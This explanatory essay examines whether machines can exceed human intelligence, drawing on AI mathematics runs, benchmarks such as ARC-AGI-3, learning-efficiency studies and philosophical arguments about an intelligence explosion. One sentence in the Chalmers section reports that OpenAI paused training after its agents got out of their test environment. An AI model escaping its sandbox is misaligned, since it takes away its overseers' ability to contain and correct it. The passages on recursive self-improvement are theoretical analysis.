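On some benchmarks, extra thinking can now add very little. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Companies have therefore turned to problems that nobody has solved. In August, an unreleased Claude model ran about sixty agents and wrote about 31 million tokens on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros satisfy it, up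 from about 42%, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes equations a few weeks later used about 4,000 times as many tokens. The two attempts used different models on different problems, so comparing them doesn't show how results improve with effort.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The run used "on the order of 10,000" agents at once for about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The $15 million often quoted as its cost is an outside estimate by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* what 300 billion output tokens would cost at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Those tokens cover every problem that OpenAI tried in the same effort. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

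The internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate of several million to about ten million dollars for a customer and perhaps one million for OpenAI.

Dividing 130 billion tokens among 10,000 agents gives 13 million each, or about 41 a second over 88 hours, which is an ordinary speed for a language model. The run was fast because so many agents worked in parallel. A single agent might have needed to write less text, since some of the 10,000 must have pursued dead ends or repeated each other's work.

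OpenAI's staff also steered the effort, setting some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group. During the run, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

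Nobody has measured how much the large number of agents contributed. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that properly comparing 10,000 agents with 1,000 would be very expensive, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report that draws on *Scientific American*. He guessed that the system for making agents collaborate accounted for less than 10% of the success, and he gave more credit to the model's own ability, its capacity to keep working for a long time, and the parallel exploration of different approaches. Because parallel exploration also uses many agents, his guess doesn't mean that one agent would have done nearly as well.

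Human mathematicians may also have made the search much smaller. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that choosing an approach is the hard part of research. On this view, agents could solve Navier–Stokes because people had already found a promising approach, which they haven't for the P versus NP problem in computer science. But several groups of experts told *Scientific American* that OpenAI's proof does not seem to follow the known approach, a method by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If they are right, the agents worked out more of the approach themselves than the commenter suggested.

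As of early December 2026, mathematicians have neither refuted the proof nor fully accepted it. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims" that it is settled and announces no decision on the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

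In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The Lean check therefore does not confirm that the paper's proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

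Mathematicians also disagree about how much the result matters. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls the forced version a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a proof for the unforced case. According to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real problem.

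### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought it would not. Bostrom's speed superintelligence avoids this problem only because it starts from a human-level mind.

Extra time should help a person much more than a dog, because repeated attempts help only a mind that has some chance of reaching an insight and can recognise it. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the insight, a million attempts give a 63% chance of reaching it at least once. A dog probably has no chance on any attempt and couldn't recognise the insight anyway. Given enough paper and patience, people can follow any step-by-step procedure that a computer can, writing down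 what they can't hold in their heads. Still, nobody knows what a good mathematician would achieve in a thousand years.

A sped-up expert would matter greatly even if she had no insights that other experts couldn't reach. An engineer who thought 100 times faster would get through the thinking of a 40-year career in about five months. If she worked for one of two rival firms, the other would have to compete with designs it might not have reached for decades.

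Something like this already happens in mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked with AI for about a year when they solved a forced version of the Euler problem. OpenAI heard rumours of their work, mistook it for a solution of Navier–Stokes, and had its own proof within days. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead a company to spend millions of dollars to publish one first.

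### Amdahl's law

Most projects include some work that faster thinking doesn't speed up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out the consequence in 1967, when he was arguing about the value of computers with many processors. Suppose a project takes time $T$, and a share $p$ of that time goes on work that becomes $s$ times faster. That work now takes $pT/s$, while the rest still takes $(1-p)T$. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole project:

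$$S = \frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 90% of the project becomes 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is $S = 1/(0.1 + 0.009)$, or about 9.2. A 1,000-fold speed-up of the same 90% raises this only to 9.9. However large $s$ becomes, $S$ can't exceed $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 here, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before.

In a laboratory the slow share is often much larger than a tenth. In an invented example, a project to improve an enzyme takes 100 days. The scientists spend 30 days reading, designing and analysing, 60 days growing cells and measuring the results, and 10 days having colleagues review the work. An AI system that does the thinking 100 times faster cuts the 30 days to 0.3. The project then takes 70.3 days, so it is 1.4 times as fast.

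Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, but a more able system could reduce it. If the system chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project would take 40.3 days and go 2.5 times as fast. That would save another 30 days, compared with the 0.3 days that infinitely fast thinking would save. The laboratory could also use robots to run experiments faster, or run them side by side if it had the equipment. A firm with faster thinking might also take on larger projects, in which thinking is a bigger share of the work.

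Human review limits speed in the same way. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and its models took another 17 to write and check the Lean version. Those 105 hours are less than 5% of the 94 days between the start of the run on 1 September and the Clay Mathematics Institute's December statement, and the review is still going on. If finding and checking the proof had taken no time at all, mathematicians would be only about four days further along in their review.

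Gusev and Bernal Neira, two engineers at Purdue University, ran into this limit when they gave groups of agents a research field and told them to make progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, proofs and draft papers than the two engineers could review in months. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who gain time by using AI, 46% lose over a quarter of that gain checking its output.

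Software can take over part of the review. Once somebody has written a proof in Lean, the software checks every step, and people only have to check whether the statement and its definitions match the intended problem. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. But the Clay Mathematics Institute wants broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and a faster computer does not make mathematicians understand a 166-page proof sooner. In the enzyme project, the firm could finish in 30.3 days instead of 40.3 by skipping the review, but it would then be choosing to delegate to the system without checking its results.

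## What handling more data adds

Faster thinking doesn't supply information that a system lacks. A language model gets information from its training, from the text in its context window, and from other copies that pass on what they have found. Each of these can give it far more information than a person could take in. But language models have needed far more data than people to learn some of the same things, and some questions can't be answered from any existing data.

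### What a model keeps from training

Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 89,000 years to read them all. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such figures for their leading models.

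No model can store all of this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could predict them only from memory. The models stored about 3.6 bits per adjustable value. At that rate, Llama 3 can store 1.5 trillion bits. Its training text is about 60 trillion characters long and would take up 60 trillion bits even if compressed very well, to one bit per character. The model can therefore hold about 2% of it.

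A language model retains mostly patterns and often-repeated facts from its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

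### What fits in the context window

A model can consult the text in its context window directly, because the window keeps it word for word. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1.05 million tokens, according to Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents. That is about ten novels, which would take a person 55 hours to read.

A model may still miss information in a text that fits in its context window. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and up to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle of a long list, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it in different words. For example, the sentence might say that somebody lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might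 be who has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

Part of the reason may be the way a model decides which earlier tokens to use. It gives each one a relevance score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token has score $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens all score zero, the weight of the relevant one is

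$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With $s = 10$, this is 96% among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Real models do this in many layers and can learn larger differences in score, so they don't necessarily get worse this quickly.

Newer models are much better at finding information in long inputs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which the model must retrieve a particular passage from among eight similar ones hidden in about a million tokens. Its Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 18.5%. In July 2026, OpenAI still warned in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that a fuller context window can "slightly impair performance".

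### Hinton's argument about copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the greatest advantage of digital systems is how much their copies can share. Many copies of one model can each read different data and work out how their values, called weights, should change. All the copies then adopt the average of the changes, so each gains from what the others read. Copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits, he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He estimates that a person's sentence carries about 100 bits, according to *Hinton*, a listener's notes on one of his talks. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of saying one every five seconds.

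This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. A teacher instead has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it from them.

Developers already train models this way. At one stage of Llama 3's training, Meta ran 128 copies of the model side by side on batches of 16 million tokens. Each copy processed its own share of the batch and calculated changes to the model, and the software combined those changes before the next batch.

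However, the number of bits exaggerates the advantage. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that eight groups of chips could train a model about equally well while exchanging 500 times less data, so most of the usual traffic can't have been necessary. The sharing also happens mainly during training. Agents at work, such as the 10,000 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, share their findings as text, and each message takes up space in the context window. Brains also need far less energy, as Hinton pointed out in a 2025 talk, according to justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*.

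### Learning from as many words as a child hears

A child may hear roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, or about 23,000 a day for twelve years. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words, so the ratio is

$$\frac{11.25 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} \approx 112{,}000$$

The comparison is slightly unfair because the model learned law, medicine and dozens of programming languages from that text, as well as how to talk. Researchers have therefore tested how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters.

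BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its main category and 10 million in a smaller one. The standard text includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. One test uses pairs such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks", and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Warstadt and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the first year's winning entries, from the University of Oslo, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in order of difficulty mostly didn't help.

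So a machine can learn much of a language's grammar from as many words as a child hears. But these tests cover only a small part of what a twelve-year-old can do. The entrants also made up for scarce data with more calculation, often going through the same text many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reports a strong relationship between the amount of calculation in training and the average score. The organisers then limited the 2025 entrants to ten passes over the text.

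### Evolution and the senses

Evolution may also have given the child a head start. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals rely mainly on innate wiring and that their learning is no better than a machine's.

Hinton (2005) concluded instead that evolution's main contribution was a good learning algorithm. He reasoned that natural selection depends only on how well each animal reproduced, which provides very little information, while the senses provide millions of bits every second. The size of the genome partly supports this view. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's $10^{14}$ or more synapses one by one. Zador accepts this, but thinks the genome contains a compressed version of the wiring diagram. Neither can yet say how much of a child's speed at learning words comes from the genome.

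Another objection is that children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that about 20 megabytes a second reach a child's brain through the optic nerves. Over the 16,000 waking hours of the first four years, this adds up to about $10^{15}$ bytes, or 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time. But consecutive moments of vision are very similar, so most of those bytes add little information. Children born blind also learn to speak well. Gwern, an essayist on AI, observes that adding images and sound has not greatly changed how fast models improve with more data. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, no entry that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. Children learn a lot about the physical world through their senses, but this doesn't seem to explain how they learn language from so few words.

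If Zador is right, it would be fairer to compare a child with a model that is already trained, because training gives the model what evolution gave the child. Each would then start the same unfamiliar task, as Chollet proposes.

### What a player must work out in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

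The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and it remained a candidate only if at least two of them finished every level. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

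The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

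A system that matched the human baseline on the first level of every five-level game, but got no further, would score 6.7%. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

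### How memory raised the score to 99.9%

On the same day, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same set of games. Each score came from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves.

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The standard harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so only about 40 frames fitted.

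OpenAI then ran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One retained the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize later did the same for Astra in its "Provider Adapter" harness. Its standard harness keeps only the visible notes that the model selects to carry forward.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
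|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private (harder) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's trained values were the same in both harnesses, so the gap must come from what it could carry over from one turn to the next. Extra thinking didn't make up for carrying over less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares Astra's score of 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort set to "none", with its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. A model that can build on its earlier conclusions apparently needs less thinking before each move.

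Better memory was not enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help but reached only 38.3% on the easier games, so Astra must have been much better at using its memory. The results also don't completely separate memory from reasoning, because most of what the harness preserved was the model's own reasoning.

Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks it is fair to use general-purpose settings that are available to any customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses built for the test, with good reason. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize also has a case for keeping the standard harness, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the games would require. But a human player remembers her plan from one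 move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems the better choice for comparing Astra with people.

On that comparison, Astra learned from less experience than people did. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead here. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, against roughly $13 for each human attempt. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% at about $75 a game, but still only 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists models from Google and Anthropic scoring above 97%.

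Astra may have had relevant practice before it saw the games. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours without having been given it. If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, Astra's small number of actions would partly reflect extensive earlier training, which counts against it under Chollet's definition.

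### What more data may not supply

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and a player who explores enough can learn everything needed to win. But when people try to predict how someone's life will go, the data leave out much of what matters.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The study had followed more than 4,000 families and collected nearly 13,000 variables, from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers gave researchers these data and six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction, material hardship (such as being unable to pay for food or rent), and whether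 the main caregiver had lost a job. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

The organisers scored the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.05 for the other outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only 10%, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.90$. If guessing the average grade were typically wrong by 0.70 points, the best entry would be wrong by 0.63.

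The organisers also made a simple model with four variables: the mother's education, her marital status, her race or ethnicity, and an earlier measure related to the outcome, such as hardship at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this model. Different methods tended to go wrong on the same families.

This doesn't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable. There were only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so a larger study might have revealed patterns that the teams missed. The expected squared error has two parts:

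$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid X] - \hat f(X))^2\big]$$

Here $X$ is what the study recorded about a family, $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat f$ is the prediction rule. The first part of the error comes from differences between families that look identical in the records. Suppose 100 families gave the same answer to every question, and ten were later evicted. The best prediction for each is a 10% risk, and a cleverer system with the same records couldn't tell which ten. This limit matters a great deal when an organisation uses such predictions to make decisions about individuals. Data on more families can reduce the second part, which is the error from not having learned the best possible rule.

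For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues went back and interviewed 40 of the families. They learned of events and circumstances that the survey had not recorded, some of which happened after the last round of data available to the teams. They concluded that people should expect unpredictability in many prediction tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

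Much more data does help predict some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish government records covering about six million people, including their jobs, incomes and diagnoses. The model was about 11% better than the best rival method at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But its predictions about individuals were still far from certain, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bank records or private messages might improve such predictions, because they contain information that surveys and registers don't. They still wouldn't show that a parent will lose her job next year if her employer hasn't yet decided to close the factory.

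## Arguments for and against machines exceeding human ability

A human forecaster wouldn't have known about the factory closure either. Limits like that apply to anyone with the same facts, so they cap what a machine can achieve without keeping it below human level. It is easy to confuse the claim that machines can exceed humans at most mental work with the claims that they will do so soon or that they will then improve themselves explosively. Someone could consistently believe that machines will outdo people at everything, but only in two centuries and without explosive self-improvement.

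### The case from physics and evolution

The argument that machines can exceed people has three premises.

1. A physical process in the brain and the rest of the body produces human intelligence.
2. Evolution settled the brain's size, power use and learning time for reasons unrelated to how intelligent a physical system can be.
3. Engineered systems don't have to share those limits.

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from medicine. A stroke in part of the left frontal lobe can leave a person able to follow a conversation but barely able to speak, and a general anaesthetic stops thought. People who believe in an immaterial soul may still deny that thought depends on the brain alone. But ability, as defined here, depends only on performance, so a chess program that beats a grandmaster has greater ability at chess even if human thought depends partly on a soul.

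The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what a resting body uses. A bigger brain would have needed more food, and a bigger head would have made birth more dangerous. A longer childhood would have left more time to learn but also more time to die before having children. Evolution also can't start a design again from scratch. The nerve fibres in the human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot that octopuses don't have because their fibres run behind the cells. People also differ greatly in ability although their brains use about the same power, so the average person is evidently not at a physical limit.

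Premise 3 is the easiest to accept. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, and its size isn't limited by the birth canal, as a human brain's is. But size and power aren't enough, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and elephants aren't cleverer than us.

Together these premises make a good case that machines can exceed human ability. They don't show how far machines could surpass the best human, or whether engineers will find a design that does so. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but it had no plan, and engineers have working brains to study. Most objections in principle concern either this search for a design or the assumption that a digital computer is the right sort of machine.

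### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules can yield every truth of arithmetic without also yielding contradictions. For any such system F strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G which in effect states that F cannot prove G. If F did prove G, F could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

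The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a mathematician can see that G is true, while a machine that works by F can't prove it, so no machine can equal a mind. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. He therefore accepts premise 1 but denies that a digital computer could do the brain's work.

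The weak step is the mathematician's insight that G is true. G follows only if F is consistent, and F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". To outdo the machine, she must know that F is consistent. She may well know this for a short list of axioms. But a machine that matched everything she would ever accept might run on an enormous program that she could hardly check for contradictions. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960.

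Penrose replied that human mathematics is sound once people have corrected their slips. But Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. Language models guess, make mistakes and revise, much as mathematicians do, rather than deriving their answers from one consistent set of axioms. Even if Lucas were right, machines' failure on sentences like G would do little to help an engineer or a lawyer compete with them.

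### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that nobody could find the right program by machine learning. They imagine an engineer with perfect data about how people behave and any learning method she likes. She must find a program $A$, of limited size, that satisfies

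$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is a situation drawn from the distribution $D$, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in that situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. The program only has to be slightly more likely than random choice to pick something a person might do.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for a large class of problems called NP, but nearly all computer scientists think no such methods exist. For the hardest NP problems, the time known methods take can double with each unit added to the problem's size. At size 100, that means about $10^{30}$ steps, or 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

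The proof covers every distribution $D$ that a computer could sample from, including ones that look like pure noise. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that human behaviour isn't an arbitrary distribution. A valid proof would have to define what makes behaviour human-like and allow for the patterns that particular learning methods find easily. Guerzhoy seems right. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet in 2006 a computer program found the shortest tour through 85,900 points from a chip design. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word a person wrote far better than chance.

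The theorem is also about imitating people, but a machine can exceed people without imitating them. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without any human games.

### Brains as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that engineers could build general intelligence only by emulating the human mind in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the mind behaves. But a brain keeps changing its own connections, exchanges energy and signals with its surroundings, and depends on its whole history. No known mathematics can model such a complex system well enough, and Landgrebe and Smith expect that none ever will.

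Landgrebe and Smith may be right that a brain can't be predicted, but their claim that general intelligence requires such a prediction is weaker. Aircraft engineers didn't need equations for a pigeon's muscles, and developers of language models don't write equations for neurons. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a model trained on samples from a complex system will fail as the system changes. Fraud detectors, for instance, can fail this way when a new type of fraud appears, but human investigators also have to relearn their work then.

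*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published a few months before ChatGPT, has a chapter arguing that machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that producing fluent, relevant text isn't mastery, but their argument then implies much less about what machines can do.

### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun has often said that machines will eventually surpass people, so he accepts the argument from physics and evolution. He objects to language models as the method. He thinks they plan badly and understand little about physical things because they lack an internal model of how the world works. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed systems that learn such a model and use it to predict the results of their actions before choosing one.

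He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, the chance of staying on course is 37% over 1,000 tokens and 0.005% over 10,000. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote an average of 13 million tokens each. Even with an error rate of one in a million, an agent would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of staying on course to the end.

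The calculation holds only if models can't recover from mistakes. But an agent can run its program, read the error message and correct the code, and reasoning models trained since 2024 often notice a mistake and start again. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because a robot that drops a glass can't go back and try a different grip. If he is right, companies will have to change their methods before machines exceed people at practical work. That would delay machines but wouldn't stop them, and companies have already added a good deal to the plain next-token predictors he first criticised.

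### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker who worked with Turing, made the classic argument that machine intelligence would grow explosively in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

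That conclusion requires more than a series of better machines. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, an endless series adds only 20 points in total. Good assumed, without giving evidence, that designers would improve at least as fast as designing became harder.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

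1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, will exist before too long unless something prevents it. He meant the timescales loosely, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for the others.

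He supports premise 1 with the possibility of simulating a brain and with the fact that unguided evolution produced intelligence. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can run on more data. Having a baby also produces a human-level mind, but parents can't extend that method to produce a superhuman one. Premise 3 relies on the principle that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

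In one of his examples, each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. If the first design takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many generations would fit into four years only if design consisted entirely of thinking. If every generation also needs a month of experiments that nobody can speed up, there can never be more than twelve generations a year. Intelligence would then grow by 10% a month, or about threefold a year, which is still alarming.

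A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Some would be structural, since intelligence might have a ceiling or each improvement might make the next one smaller. Others would be circumstantial, such as a war or an energy shortage. Chalmers took motivational defeaters most seriously, in which people or machines decide not to continue. Something like this happened on a small scale in September 2026, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents got out of their test environment, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

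### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against premise 3 and the idea of an explosion. He points out that sustained, accelerating growth is rare, so predicting it requires strong evidence. He adds that ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that computers face physical limits. Exponential growth in computing has also often produced only steady improvement in performance, he notes, which is consistent with the chess calculation above.

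His physical argument is sound, but the limits may be a long way off. If a 100-megawatt data centre doubled its power use every year, after 31 years it would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Builders would struggle to supply enough power much earlier, but perhaps not before machines had far exceeded human ability.

The best evidence that ideas become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found a similar pattern in agriculture and medicine. However, a better AI system, unlike a better variety of maize, may add to the research in its own field. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the supply of research could grow faster than its difficulty.

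### How the returns to research decide the matter

Economists often describe research by an equation of this form, here without its constants:

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

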